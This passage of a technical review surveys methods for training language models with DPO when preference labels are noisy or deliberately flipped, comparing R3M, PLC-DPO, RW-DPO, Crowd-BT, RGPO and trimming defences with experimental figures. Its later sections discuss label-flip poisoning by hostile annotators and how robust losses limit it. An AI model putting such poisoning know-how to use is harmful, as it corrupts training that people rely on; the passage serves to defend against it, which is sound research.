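R3M's gains are consistent but mostly small, and both methods largely fail when a quarter of the labels are reversed. Results also varied widely across the ten training runs. For Hopper with 6% of labels reversed, R3M's standard deviation was 0.43, compared with an average of 0.29.

The researchers then trained Llama-2 7B on human labels without adding any flips, and Claude 3 Sonnet compared its responses with those of the model before preference training. On HH-RLHF, the win rate was 59.9% for DPO and 64.1% for R3M. On summaries, it was 57.7% for DPO and 62.1% for R3M. Each figure comes from 800 prompts and has a margin of error of over 3 points, so R3M's gains over DPO are plausible but not certain. A simpler method trained a first DPO model, dropped the pairs with the lowest margins under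 that model, and trained again. Its win rate was 62.6% on summaries but only 55.1% on HH-RLHF.

R3M gave a nonzero shift to 1.2% of the HH-RLHF labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Claude agreed with these labels less often than with the rest, so a nonzero shift is some evidence that a label is wrong. But the number of nonzero shifts depends on λ, so these percentages aren't estimates of the flip rates.

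### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sorts labels into three states. A clean label should count as usual, a flipped one should count in reverse, and a tied one should push the two responses towards equal rewards.

Each training step starts with the DPO margin m. The method subtracts a running average of recent margins and divides by their running standard deviation, which gives a standardised margin z. It then calculates three scores:

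- clean: log π_clean + z/τ
- flipped: log π_flip − z/τ
- tied: log π_tie − |z|/τ′

The π values are starting weights for the three states, and τ and τ′ control how quickly the evidence becomes decisive. Exponentiating the scores and scaling them to sum to one gives each state's weight. With equal starting weights and τ = τ′ = 1, a label with z = −2 gets weights of 96% for flipped, 2% for clean and 2% for tied. At z = 0, each state has a weight of one third.

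The three weights mix three losses: −log σ(m) for clean, −log σ(−m) for flipped and log(1 + e^|m|) for tied. The tied loss is lowest when the margin is zero. The method then blends this mixture with the ordinary DPO loss, relying more on the mixture when one state dominates. A label that looks flipped can therefore keep some of its usual effect on training. If m and z are both −2 in the example above, the mixture must make up more than 91% of the blend before training pushes the model against the label.

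Subtracting the average margin can give a negative z to a label the model agrees with. A successful model agrees with most labels, so the average margin is positive, and a small positive margin can fall below it. If the average and the standard deviation are both 1, a label with a margin of 0.5 has z = −0.5 and a flip weight of 58%. This may be why Luo and colleagues found that, in a language model, PLC-DPO's corrections fell on clean and flipped labels about equally.

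The weight on the tied state rises only slightly when people disagree. Cho and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, which has several annotators per pair. The average tie weight was 0.081 for pairs on which annotators agreed, 0.090 for pairs on which they disagreed and 0.100 for pairs that most of them called a tie. Cho and colleagues warn against using the weights to audit the labels, because the weights only describe which training step the current model supports.

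### RW-DPO: a weight between reversed and trusted

Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, gives each record its own reliability weight w. The probability of the recorded label becomes

wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m).

The formula is ordinary DPO at w = 1. At w = 1/2 the label has no effect, and at w = 0 it is treated as reversed. If every weight equals 1 − ε, the formula is the flip likelihood.

If the weights were unconstrained, they could make any model fit by being 1 for every label that matches the model's prediction and 0 for the rest. So RW-DPO adds a penalty on u = −log w, where u is zero for a trusted label and infinite for a reversed one. The penalty rises steeply at first, with slope λ, so a small contradiction between label and model doesn't lower the weight. It then levels off, so the penalty for treating a label as completely reversed is finite.

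The method starts with an ordinary DPO fit in which every label has weight 1. It then divides each margin by a robust estimate of the standard deviation, without subtracting the average, so a negative value still means that the model ranks the two responses in the opposite order from the label. A label keeps its full weight unless its standardised margin is below a cutoff, −c. The model then trains with the new weights, and the reweighting and training repeat.

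With c = 1, for instance, a label at −2 gets a weight of 0.73 on the first update. A lower weight reduces the slope of the penalty, so the next update can lower the weight further. The final weight depends on a second setting, the weight at which the penalty stops rising. If this is 0.3, labels below −1.87 eventually reach a weight of zero and count in reverse. If it is 0.005, every label keeps a weight of at least 0.61, so none reverses.

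Unlike R3M's theory, RW-DPO's covers a fixed share of wrong labels. Luo and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, RW-DPO recovers the direction of the true weights and finds all flips above a certain reward difference if the first fit points in roughly the right direction. But the proof requires typical reward differences to grow faster than log n as the dataset grows, and collecting more records doesn't make annotators more decisive. The bound on the error also more than triples with each round of updates, so the proof doesn't show that repeating the updates helps. The theory doesn't cover the settings used in the language-model experiments.

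The theory also doesn't guarantee the right scale for the rewards. Labels on easy pairs are nearly always right whatever the scale, so only close pairs provide information about it. Flips on close pairs look like ordinary errors and make annotators seem less decisive than they are.

### RW-DPO in simulations

Luo and colleagues simulated datasets with 2,000 or 8,000 pairs, 10 or 50 Gaussian features, and true reward differences with standard deviations from 1 to 2.5. They flipped labels at random and ran each of 12 settings 100 times. The relative error is the distance between the estimated and true feature weights, divided by the length of the true weights.

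| Method | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.162 | 0.364 | 0.563 | 0.728 | 0.872 |
| Flip likelihood | 0.311 | 0.212 | 0.289 | 0.404 | 0.634 |
| ℓ1 shifts, as in R3M | 0.466 | 0.252 | 0.302 | 0.406 | 0.611 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.300 | 0.424 | 0.630 |
| RW-DPO | 0.178 | 0.227 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.612 |

Averaged over the four positive flip rates, the error was 0.381 for RW-DPO, 0.385 for the flip likelihood and 0.632 for DPO. RW-DPO's clearest advantage over the flip likelihood is on clean data, where it does only slightly worse than DPO. The flip likelihood does worse there because Luo and colleagues restricted it to positive flip rates. If a rate of zero were also allowed, it would match DPO.

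Nearly all the improvement came from correcting the scale of the rewards. As expected with Gaussian features, every method had about the same error in direction. Luo and colleagues also tested skewed features with flips that depended on an irrelevant feature. In that test, RW-DPO's estimate was about 32° from the true direction on average, compared with 34° for DPO. With 40% of labels flipped, every method was off by nearly 60°.

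Another test put flips only on pairs that differed by at least 3.5, with 5% or 10% of all labels flipped:

| Method | Flips found | Clean labels flagged | Flags that were flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| Trimming | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% |
| ℓ1 shifts | 99% | 35% | 19% |

Trimming, which removes the labels that the model rates least likely, did about as well as RW-DPO. When flips could occur at any difference above 1.5, RW-DPO found 70% of them, and 83% of the labels it flagged had been flipped. With settings that allow reversal, it reversed 27% of these flips, and 98% of its reversals were correct.

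These conditions are favourable because the model has the correct form and every method was tuned using clean labels for a fifth of the data, which developers rarely have. In a language-model experiment with randomly flipped labels, at most half of the labels that RW-DPO flagged were actually flipped.

### Why removing surprising labels makes a model overconfident

Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model without any flips, and 88% of them choose the better response in a pair. Removing the least likely 12% of labels removes every vote for the worse response, so the fitted difference becomes infinite. Reversing those labels has the same effect.

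The same thing happens with many features. After trimming, a straight line (or a plane, with more features) may separate the labels perfectly, and a logistic fit then has no finite solution. Čížek (2006), in *Trimmed Likelihood-based Estimation in Binary Regression Models*, shows that the problem doesn't depend on how much data is trimmed. At the true weights, expected and surprising outcomes balance exactly, and any trimming that removes surprising outcomes but keeps the expected ones for the same features destroys this balance. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, trimming had a relative error of 0.722 on clean data, more than four times DPO's. A small penalty on large weights kept the fit finite.

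Čížek's remedy removes the pairs on which the model is most certain, whichever response won. This keeps the balance but discards correct labels on easy pairs. In simulations that kept 75 of 100 observations, the trimmed fit had a mean squared error of 1.01 on clean data, compared with 0.26 for the ordinary fit. With 5% extreme outliers, the trimmed fit's error was 1.04 and the ordinary fit's was 2.04. Using the trimmed fit only to set weights for a second fit gave an error of 0.35 on clean data and 0.38 with the outliers.

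A large network can fit all its training labels even without trimming. Dropping or reversing the labels that conflict with its predictions removes the conflicts that would have limited its confidence, so early stopping or a penalty has to limit it instead.

### When the first fit is biased

All three correction methods use a model trained on the labels to decide which of those labels look wrong. Luo and colleagues give an example in which this fails completely. Suppose the true reward depends only on quality, but annotators flip every label where quality and a mixed score (quality plus 0.73 times length) favor different responses. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, this flips 20% of the labels. When reward differences are large, the recorded labels match the mixed score almost perfectly. An ordinary fit therefore gives weight to length, and hardly any label contradicts it,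 so RW-DPO has nothing to correct.

A similar problem can arise if a model happens to learn a wrong preference early in training. It will then reverse correct labels and learn from the reversed ones. PLC-DPO limits this by starting with ordinary DPO and correcting labels only when one state clearly dominates. Without these precautions, its average win rate against DPO fell from 59% to 49%.

Cho and colleagues also checked whether the flip weights reflect more than the model's own predictions. With 20% of labels corrupted, a corrupted label had a higher flip weight than an uncorrupted one in 73% of random pairings, where chance would give 50%. On clean data, labels that conflicted with a separate reward model's rankings had higher flip weights than labels that matched them in 78% of pairings. These results make it unlikely that the model kept reinforcing its own errors in these tests, but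 the separate reward model may have learned the same bias from similar data.

### When a minority preference looks like an error

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, asked 25 people to compare two images generated from a prompt about a girl who used to be a cat. Eighteen preferred the left image and seven preferred the right, but the dataset's only label favoured the right. A model that has learned the majority's preference would flag this label as suspect, although more than a quarter of the people agreed with it.

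Zhang and colleagues' method, Adaptive-DPO, deliberately treats sincere minority choices like mistakes. They call both "minority samples", and the method gives less weight to labels that the model contradicts or whose margins vary between versions of the model during training. The argument is that a single image generator can't satisfy conflicting tastes, and both kinds of label pull it away from what most people like. When they flipped 20% of labels at random, the trained model's score on one measure of image quality fell from 0.16 to 0.00. This shows that errors do harm, but it is little evidence about sincere minority choices, because random flips don't reflect anyone's taste.

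It's impossible to tell a sincere minority choice from a slip by looking at a single label, but asking for reasons can help. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), annotators judged how the meanings of two sentences relate and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation supported its label. If it did, the label counted as legitimate variation, and otherwise as an error. GPT-4 was the best automatic method for telling errors from variation, but it did worse than people. Explanations take extra time to write, and existing preference datasets seldom contain them.

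### Should developers remove suspicious labels?

The best evidence in favour comes from *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), which compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored the trained model's responses with a reward model. The most successful method checked every label against six public reward models and removed the labels that a majority of them disagreed with. The table also shows the results of reversing those labels instead.

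| Dataset | No cleaning | Labels removed | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the labels identified as bad raised the score on all four datasets, whereas reversing them lowered it on three. Yeh and Li tested both treatments with five ways of identifying bad labels, and removal beat reversal in 16 of 20 comparisons.

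These results weaken the case for reversing labels. If more than half of the flagged labels are flips, reversing them should help more than removing them, because a corrected label still carries information. Cho and colleagues make this argument for correction over filtering. The results suggest either that most flagged labels were right or that many flagged pairs had no clearly better response, and so no preference worth learning.

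Some of Yeh and Li's results are hard to attribute to wrong labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the labels that all six reward models rejected lowered the score from 6.32 to 3.27, although the more successful majority rule removes all of those labels and more. Another method kept the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags, without checking the labels, and scored 6.72 on HH-RLHF and 7.03 on PKU-SafeRLHF, better than no cleaning in both cases. The reward model that scored the responses may also favor the same kinds of responses as the six used to choose the data.

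Removing suspect labels is hardest to justify for questions of taste. A committee of reward models mostly reflects majority preferences, so it will remove sincere minority votes along with mistakes, and this will raise an average score based on similar preferences. This objection mostly disappears for questions with a correct answer, such as calculations.

Developers can also send suspicious labels to people for review, as *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* describes. This puts extra votes where they are most useful, but a few votes won't settle every case. If 95% of people prefer the other response, three new annotators will all reject the recorded label 86% of the time. If the split is 18 to 7, as it was for the two images, all three will still reject it 37% of the time.

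## How can careless and hostile annotators be handled?

A developer who knows which person gave each label can estimate how reliable that person is and weight their labels accordingly. This works well against people who guess or misread the instructions, if each of them labels enough pairs. Deliberate errors are harder, because a few wrong labels barely change a person's estimated reliability. If an attacker controls a fixed share of the labels, some error remains however large the dataset is, so keeping that share small matters at least as much as the choice of loss function.

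### One reliability per person

If a fifth of the labels come from annotators who choose at random, a likelihood with a single 10% flip rate needs about nine times as many votes as clean data at a reward difference of 4. If the developer can identify those annotators and drop their labels, 1.25 times as many votes are enough.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, gave each annotator k a reliability ηₖ, the probability that they record the true preference. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives a label with signed margin m the probability

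ηₖσ(m) + (1 − ηₖ)σ(−m).

This is the flip likelihood with a separate flip rate, 1 − ηₖ, for each person. At ηₖ = 1 it is the Bradley-Terry model. At ηₖ = 1/2 the label has probability 1/2 whatever the rewards are, so labels from someone who guesses at random have no effect on the fit. At ηₖ = 0 the model reverses every label, which is correct for someone who misunderstood the question and always picked the worse response.

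Suppose one response is clearly better than the other, and the model starts with even odds on which one it is. Each vote multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen response by η/(1 − η), where η is the annotator's reliability, so each vote adds log[η/(1 − η)] to the log odds. An annotator with a reliability of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, while five annotators at 0.6 have a combined weight of 2.03. If those five disagree with the first annotator, a majority vote favours their choice by five to one, but Crowd-BT gives the first annotator's choice a 54% probability of being the better response. A vote from an annotator at 0.2 has a weight of −1.39, so it counts in favour of the other response.

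The weights are less extreme when the model scores two responses equally. At this margin of zero, a label's weight is η − 1/2, so four labels from annotators with η = 0.6 have the same total weight as one from an annotator with η = 0.9.

Someone with poor judgment may err often on close pairs and hardly ever on easy ones. A separate noise scale for each person, σ(m/τₖ), describes this pattern better than η does, but it can't represent someone who reverses their answers. Chen and colleagues compared both models on 12,728 judgments about which of two documents is harder to read. Against expert reading levels, the plain Bradley-Terry model ordered 68.2% of document pairs correctly, the noise-scale model 68.6% and Crowd-BT 69.8%. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting lowered accuracy to 66.9%. The annotators were fairly good at this task, so there was little carelessness to correct.

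### Estimating reliability without the right answers

Overlapping labels can reveal reliability even if nobody knows the right answers. On clear-cut pairs, the earlier agreement formula links the rate A₁₂ at which annotators 1 and 2 agree to their reliabilities:

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2η₁ − 1)(2η₂ − 1).

With three annotators there are three such equations and three unknowns. If the agreement rates are 74% for the first and second annotators, 58% for the first and third, and 56% for the second and third, then

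(2η₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64,

and η₁ is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 and 0.6 for the other two.

Honest disagreement on close pairs makes annotators look less reliable than they are. When the three annotators judge the same pairs, this disagreement shrinks the estimate of 2η − 1 by the same factor for each of them, so the estimates rank the annotators correctly but are too low. Correcting them requires easy pairs or many linked comparisons, as it does for a single flip rate.

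Annotators don't need to judge the same pairs for their reliability to be estimated, as long as the pairs share responses. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 annotators who gave 4,000 labels on 100 items. When every label was on a different pair, the estimated reliabilities correlated at 0.96 with the true ones, the same as when ten people judged each of 400 pairs. But each item appeared in about 80 comparisons. In a preference dataset most responses appear in only one, so the reward model has to connect annotators through features that many responses share.

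The equation above has a second solution, because the square root of 0.64 can also be −0.8. This makes the first annotator's reliability 0.1 and reverses the other two reliabilities. Like the likelihood with a single flip rate, Crowd-BT fits equally well after reversing every reward and every reliability. Chen and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the rewards finite, but it treats positive and negative rewards alike, so it can't determine which direction is correct either.

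The usual way out is to trust the majority. Chen and colleagues start every η at 1 and fit the rewards first, and Cao and colleagues start each annotator between 0.5 and 1. A few checked answers do the same job when the majority is wrong. The table shows the share of item pairs that each method ordered correctly in simulations with ten votes on each of 400 pairs:

| Average η | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, all η start at 1 | Crowd-BT, η starts from five checked pairs |
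|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |

In the last row, most annotators tend to pick the worse item. Crowd-BT, when initialized to treat annotators as reliable, learns almost exactly the reverse of the correct order. Five checked pairs are enough to correct the direction. They make no difference in the first two rows, which are closer to most labeling projects.

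A majority can also be wrong on only some of the pairs. Suppose three annotators always pick the longer response, two others always pick the better one, and the longer response is better in 60% of pairs. The first three always agree with each other, so the best-fitting solution gives them a reliability of 1 and the two careful annotators a reliability of 0.6.

### RGPO: reliability in language-model training

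*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses annotator reliability to prepare data for DPO and similar losses. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), assumes that in each comparison the first response is better, the second is better, or they are tied. For each annotator, it estimates a three-by-three table of the probability of each vote in each case. The table can show, for instance, that an annotator often votes for a tie when one response is better, which a single η can't show.

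The method estimates the tables with expectation-maximisation, as RE-PO does with flip rates, but uses only the votes, not the texts. It then drops the pairs that are most likely ties and trains on the rest.

Each remaining pair gets a weight that depends on how far reliable annotators agree. If H is the entropy in bits of the reliability-weighted vote, the weight is

½[tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1].

At the default λ = 1, a pair with an evenly split vote gets a weight of 0.50 and a pair with a unanimous vote gets 0.88, so the split pair still counts more than half as much.

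Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, which has about four votes on each of 10,461 comparisons, and on HelpSteer2. They trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with DPO, IPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the ordinary method first and RGPO second in each cell:

| Loss | Llama, MultiPref | Qwen, MultiPref | Llama, HelpSteer2 | Qwen, HelpSteer2 |
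|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6%, 38.3% | 50.8%, 52.0% | 28.8%, 31.8% | 44.3%, 46.4% |
| SimPO | 60.5%, 63.3% | 73.1%, 80.1% | 28.6%, 40.3% | 31.0%, 38.5% |
| IPO | 42.0%, 42.9% | 54.6%, 55.8% | 38.7%, 38.8% | 47.6%, 48.2% |

RGPO scores higher in all 12 comparisons, with a median gain of about 2.4 points. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, it scores higher in 10 of 12. The gains are largest for SimPO on HelpSteer2, where ordinary SimPO made both models worse than before preference training. Qwen scored 49.1% before training, and no method using HelpSteer2 returned it to that level, with or without RGPO.

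It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from knowing which annotators are reliable. Huang and colleagues tested the two steps separately for DPO on Llama and MultiPref. The estimated labels alone raised the win rate from 35.6% to 37.5%, and the weights alone raised it to 35.8%. But the estimated labels also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, which removed about a fifth of the training pairs. Dropping contested pairs without considering who cast the votes might have helped just as much.

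Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with a simpler filter, which dropped votes that annotators had marked as unsure and reached 36.1%. But that filter removed only 4% of individual votes, so the comparison doesn't settle the question. A better comparison would drop the same number of pairs according to how evenly the votes split.

The evidence that the weights help is even weaker. The win rate was highest (39.1%) with λ = 3, which makes the weights nearly equal (all between 0.50 and 0.66), and lowest (36.1%) with λ = 0.5, which separates the pairs most sharply. On Arena-Hard, λ = 1 did best, and neither benchmark showed a steady trend. Each setting seems to have been trained only once, so differences of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance.

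### When people label few pairs or have no names

Reliability is hard to estimate from a small number of labels. Someone who is right on 80% of clear-cut pairs will usually get between 12 and 19 right out of 20. Vote weights calculated directly from those scores would range from 0.41 to 2.94, when the correct weight is 1.39. Someone who gets five out of five right has an estimated η of 1 and an infinite weight, but one in 32 people guessing at random would also get all five right.

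Reliability estimates can be misleading when annotators label few pairs. On MultiPref, the average reliability score was 0.65, and Huang and colleagues found that most annotators with scores below 0.4 had labeled too few pairs for a stable estimate. In the reading-level data, Crowd-BT rated about half of the 624 annotators as perfect, but they gave only about 20 judgments each, so many of those ratings could easily be luck.

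A prior makes the estimates less extreme. If every annotator starts as though they had already labeled ten pairs and got eight right, five correct answers out of five give an η of 0.87 and a weight of 1.87. But an annotator who guesses keeps some undeserved influence until they have labeled enough pairs to reveal the guessing.

Cao and colleagues update each annotator's estimated reliability, η, during training, which causes a related problem even for prolific annotators. Each batch moves η only a tenth of the way toward its new value, so the starting value still determines 66% of the estimate for someone who appears in four batches. If each batch contains one label from a person, their estimate depends mainly on their last 20 or so labels, even if they have provided hundreds.

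A single flip probability per annotator may also be too simple, since the same person can judge code well but poetry badly. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* describes an algorithm that estimates a flip probability for each annotator and can let it vary with the pair being compared. Letting it vary requires even more labels per annotator.

HelpSteer2 doesn't include annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues used each vote's position in the record as a substitute. This gave them six stand-in annotators with reliabilities from 0.48 to 0.70. They take this range, along with differences in the level and spread of the scores, as evidence that the positions carry useful information. But the positions may differ for other reasons. If developers collected extra votes on pairs that were hard to judge, for example, the later positions would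 look less reliable even if all the annotators were equally good.

Without annotators' names or a good substitute, the model has to use a single flip rate for all annotators. This mainly limits researchers who rely on published datasets. Developers who collect their own labels can usually avoid it, because they have to know whom to pay.

### The error that more data can't remove

Reliability scores are a weak defence against deliberate errors. Someone who falsifies 5 labels out of 100 gets an η of about 0.95, the same as a careful person who makes five honest mistakes. The false labels may do far more damage, because honest mistakes are more or less random.

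Worst-case theory, as in Huber's contamination model, limits the share of wrong labels but makes no assumption about which ones are wrong. Suppose that 5% of the votes on a pair may be corrupted in any way, and that the better response wins 76% of the recorded votes. If all the corrupted votes went against it, it won 80% of the honest ones. If they all went in its favour, it won only 74.7%. More votes would make the 76% estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow this range, because 5% of the votes could still be corrupted.

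The corresponding reward difference is between 1.08 and 1.39. The range is much wider for lopsided pairs. If a response wins 95% of the recorded votes, the difference could be anything from 2.89 to infinity. A guarantee about rewards is possible only if the differences are bounded.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* makes that assumption and several others. Both the reward and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next over H steps must be linear in d known features. Annotators must follow the Bradley-Terry model except in the corrupted records. The algorithm must be given ε, the share of records that an attacker may have changed.

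The method first filters out records with unusual features, because an attacker may change the responses as well as the labels. It then learns the reward from the fraction 1 − ε of the records that the model can fit best, alternating between choosing the records whose labels are most likely under the current reward and refitting the reward to them. Finally, it searches for a good policy with an algorithm that tolerates corrupted data. Under the weaker assumptions about the data, it also allows for uncertainty in the reward by preferring policies that do well even if the reward is less favourable than estimated.

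The guarantee limits the gap in average reward between the learned policy and a good target policy. The limit is a constant times a function of ε, and the function depends on how much the data cover:

| What the data cover | Limit grows in proportion to | Value at ε = 1% | Value at ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction in feature space | ε·exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| The target policy's behaviour (bounded coverage ratio) | √ε | 0.10 | 0.01 |
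| The target policy's behaviour (low relative condition number) | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |

None of these depends on the number of records. Full coverage gives the best rate for very small ε, but at ε = 1% that rate is hardly better than √ε.

The constants make the limits far too loose to use as forecasts. The √ε result includes a factor of d^(3/2), which is about 32,000 for 1,000 features. The two weaker results also include a factor κ, the steepest slope of the curve that turns choice probabilities back into reward differences. κ is about 5 if the rewards of any two responses differ by at most 1 unit, and about 150 if they can differ by 5. The results are more useful for showing that the damage can shrink towards zero as the corrupted share does, even if the attacker sees the whole dataset first.

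### Trimming pairs by the damage they could do

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who can flip up to K labels but can't change the texts. Their defence removes the K pairs on which a flip would do the most damage, without trying to identify which labels were flipped.

Before training starts, the developer can calculate the damage a label flip could do, because it doesn't depend on the state of the model. This holds when the policy is a linear model of fixed features. Let v be the difference between the winner's features and the loser's. The gradient of a record is −βσ(−m)v with the recorded label and βσ(m)v with the reverse. Since σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1, a flip always changes the gradient by βv, so the possible damage is s = β‖v‖.

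The score s is also the same for either label, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't influence which pairs the defence removes. Right and wrong labels on a pair therefore have the same chance of removal, which avoids the overconfidence caused by removing surprising labels. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, trimming doesn't change the true weights, but it leaves fewer pairs to estimate them from.

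Let δ be the highest score among the remaining pairs and N the original number of pairs. Yang and colleagues prove that, for any set of up to K flips, the average gradient differs from the clean, untrimmed one by at most

(Kδ + sum of the K highest scores)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

The first term accounts for the loss of good data, and the second for flips among the remaining pairs. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, 100 with a score of 1 and the rest with a score of 0.2, and the attacker can flip 100 labels. Without a defence, the flips can shift the gradient by up to 0.10. Trimming lowers this to 0.022, but the term for lost data adds 0.12, for a total of 0.142.

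This formula always gives a larger number than the worst case for ordinary DPO, which is the sum of the K highest scores divided by N, so it can't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Trimming helps only if the actual loss from removing good data is well below the allowance. Yang and colleagues say their guarantee isn't meant to rank methods.

They divide the gradient bound by μ, the smallest curvature of the loss in the region where training happens. This limits how far the trained policy's weights can be from those of clean DPO at any point in training, but the limit is weak when μ is small. They also propose a penalty of strength λ on distance from the reference model's weights, which replaces μ with μ + λ but adds a bias of up to λR, where R is the radius of the region.

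A softer version keeps all the pairs but reduces the weight of the K most dangerous ones. In the main experiment, the most dangerous pair kept 9% of its weight and the K pairs together kept about 38%.

That experiment used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset built from Reddit votes. The policy was a linear model of 384 text features rather than a full language model. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels and measured the KL divergence between the policy from DPO on the unflipped labels and the policy from each method, so lower is better. In one test, where the flips had the largest possible effect on the gradient, the divergence was 0.155 for DPO, 0.018 for trimming and 0.064 for the softer version. Trimming removed all the flipped labels in this test, so its remaining divergence came only from losing 30% of the data.

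In a second test, the flips pushed the policy towards a target chosen by the attacker. With the same penalty applied to all three methods, the divergence was 0.130 for DPO, 0.123 for the softer version and 0.118 for trimming. Trimming itself therefore reduced the divergence by only 9% compared with DPO.

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of flipped labels in SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. With 20% to 30% of labels flipped, both versions with the penalty stayed closer to clean DPO than ordinary DPO did. With fewer flips, the loss of good data and the bias from the penalty could outweigh the benefit, so a developer facing a small attack may do better without this defence. The researchers describe 30% as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks.

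The budget K is another weakness. If K is lower than the true number of flips, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the method discards good data. The method is also judged by how closely it matches DPO on the original labels, which may already contain plenty of ordinary errors.

### Screening, gold questions and duplicate labels

Before training, developers can also test annotators when they apply, plant gold questions (pairs with a known answer), or ask several people about the same pair. These measures can reduce the share of wrong labels, whereas a robust loss limits their effect.

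There is little evidence that screening annotators helps. InstructGPT's unscreened contractors agreed with each other at least as often as the screened ones. A test on entry also can't detect annotators who become careless later.

Gold questions provide an ongoing check on annotators. If an annotator must get at least eight out of ten right, a guesser passes 5% of the time, someone who is right 80% of the time passes 68% of the time, and someone who is right 95% of the time passes 99% of the time. Ten questions can therefore catch guessers but can't reliably separate good annotators from mediocre ones. A reliability model can go further by using all of a person's labels, with the gold questions to determine whether those labels tend to be correct or reversed.

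Preference data rarely come with known answers. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a pair as gold if more than ten annotators have judged it and at least 90% agree. This works against scattered carelessness but not against a bias that annotators share. The selected pairs would also be mostly easy, like other planted pairs.

Each duplicate label could have gone to a new pair instead. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with 4,000 labels in total, Crowd-BT ordered 95.5% of item pairs correctly when every label was on a different pair, 89.3% when 400 pairs got ten labels each, and 79.3% when 200 pairs got 20 each. Duplicates are more useful in preference datasets, where few responses appear in more than one pair, but a developer could duplicate a small share of the pairs and still learn a lot about each annotator.

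Collecting several labels per pair lets accurate annotators outvote hostile ones, which no loss function can do. If 5% of annotators are hostile and everyone else is right, 5% of single labels can be wrong. With three randomly assigned people per pair, hostile annotators form a majority on only 0.7% of pairs. This takes three times as many labels, and the calculation fails if one person controls many accounts or annotators can choose their own pairs.

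Limiting how much each person can label costs much less. Chen and colleagues capped contributions to the reading-level dataset at 40 judgments per person so that a few prolific people couldn't dominate it. As a result, nobody could supply more than 0.3% of the labels, which also limits the damage one hostile annotator can do.

Developers can also decide whom to ask as the labels come in. Chen and colleagues' method chooses the next pair and annotator by how much information the answer should give about the items and the annotator. On the reading-level data, it reached 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the labels. In simulations where it considered only the information about the items, accuracy rose quickly at first and then fell, because the method kept sending pairs to unreliable annotators.

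## How much do robust methods improve trained models?

In the most informative language-model comparison, the two best methods, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, maintained their performance with up to 30% of labels flipped, while ordinary DPO lost about 15 points of win rate. A simpler correction recovered at most about a third of that loss. But PLC-DPO and RW-DPO also beat DPO with no labels flipped, and they ranked held-out pairs less accurately, so label correction can't fully explain their advantage. Most of these tests used random flips, and in a study of errors that followed a pattern, plain training usually did better than a robust method.

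### How much damage do flips do?

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that raising the noise rate by ten percentage points could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points, but only once the noise rate was above 40%. Below 30%, the same increase lowered the win rate by less than ten points. The paper is probably the source of the common claim that ten more points of noise can lower the win rate by about 30%, which leaves out this condition. Models trained with 45% noise still won more than half of their comparisons, but those trained on purely random labels won less than half, so training had made them worse. Estimates of the flip rate in HH-RLHF range from 15% or less to 37%, so the steepest losses probably occur at higher noise rates than most real datasets have.

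Im and Li found a similar curve when they trained Llama models with up to half the labels flipped. The models learned to tell statements that express a trait from statements that don't. When the trait was willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents that can't communicate), accuracy fell little until the flip rate was fairly high. When the trait was a desire to remove safety precautions, accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly towards 50%. In Llama-3.1-8B's internal representation, the two groups of statements were 18.3 units apart for acausal trades but only 5.1 for safety precautions. The pattern was the same with DPO and two other losses.

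Im and Li's theory also implies that when the groups are close together, the number of records needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². Raising the flip rate from 10% to 40% would therefore require about 16 times as many records. They suggest measuring the separation before training and choosing a robust loss if it is small. But flips also multiply the measured separation by 1 − 2ε, so a small value could mean a hard task or many wrong labels. They leave tests of robust losses to future work.

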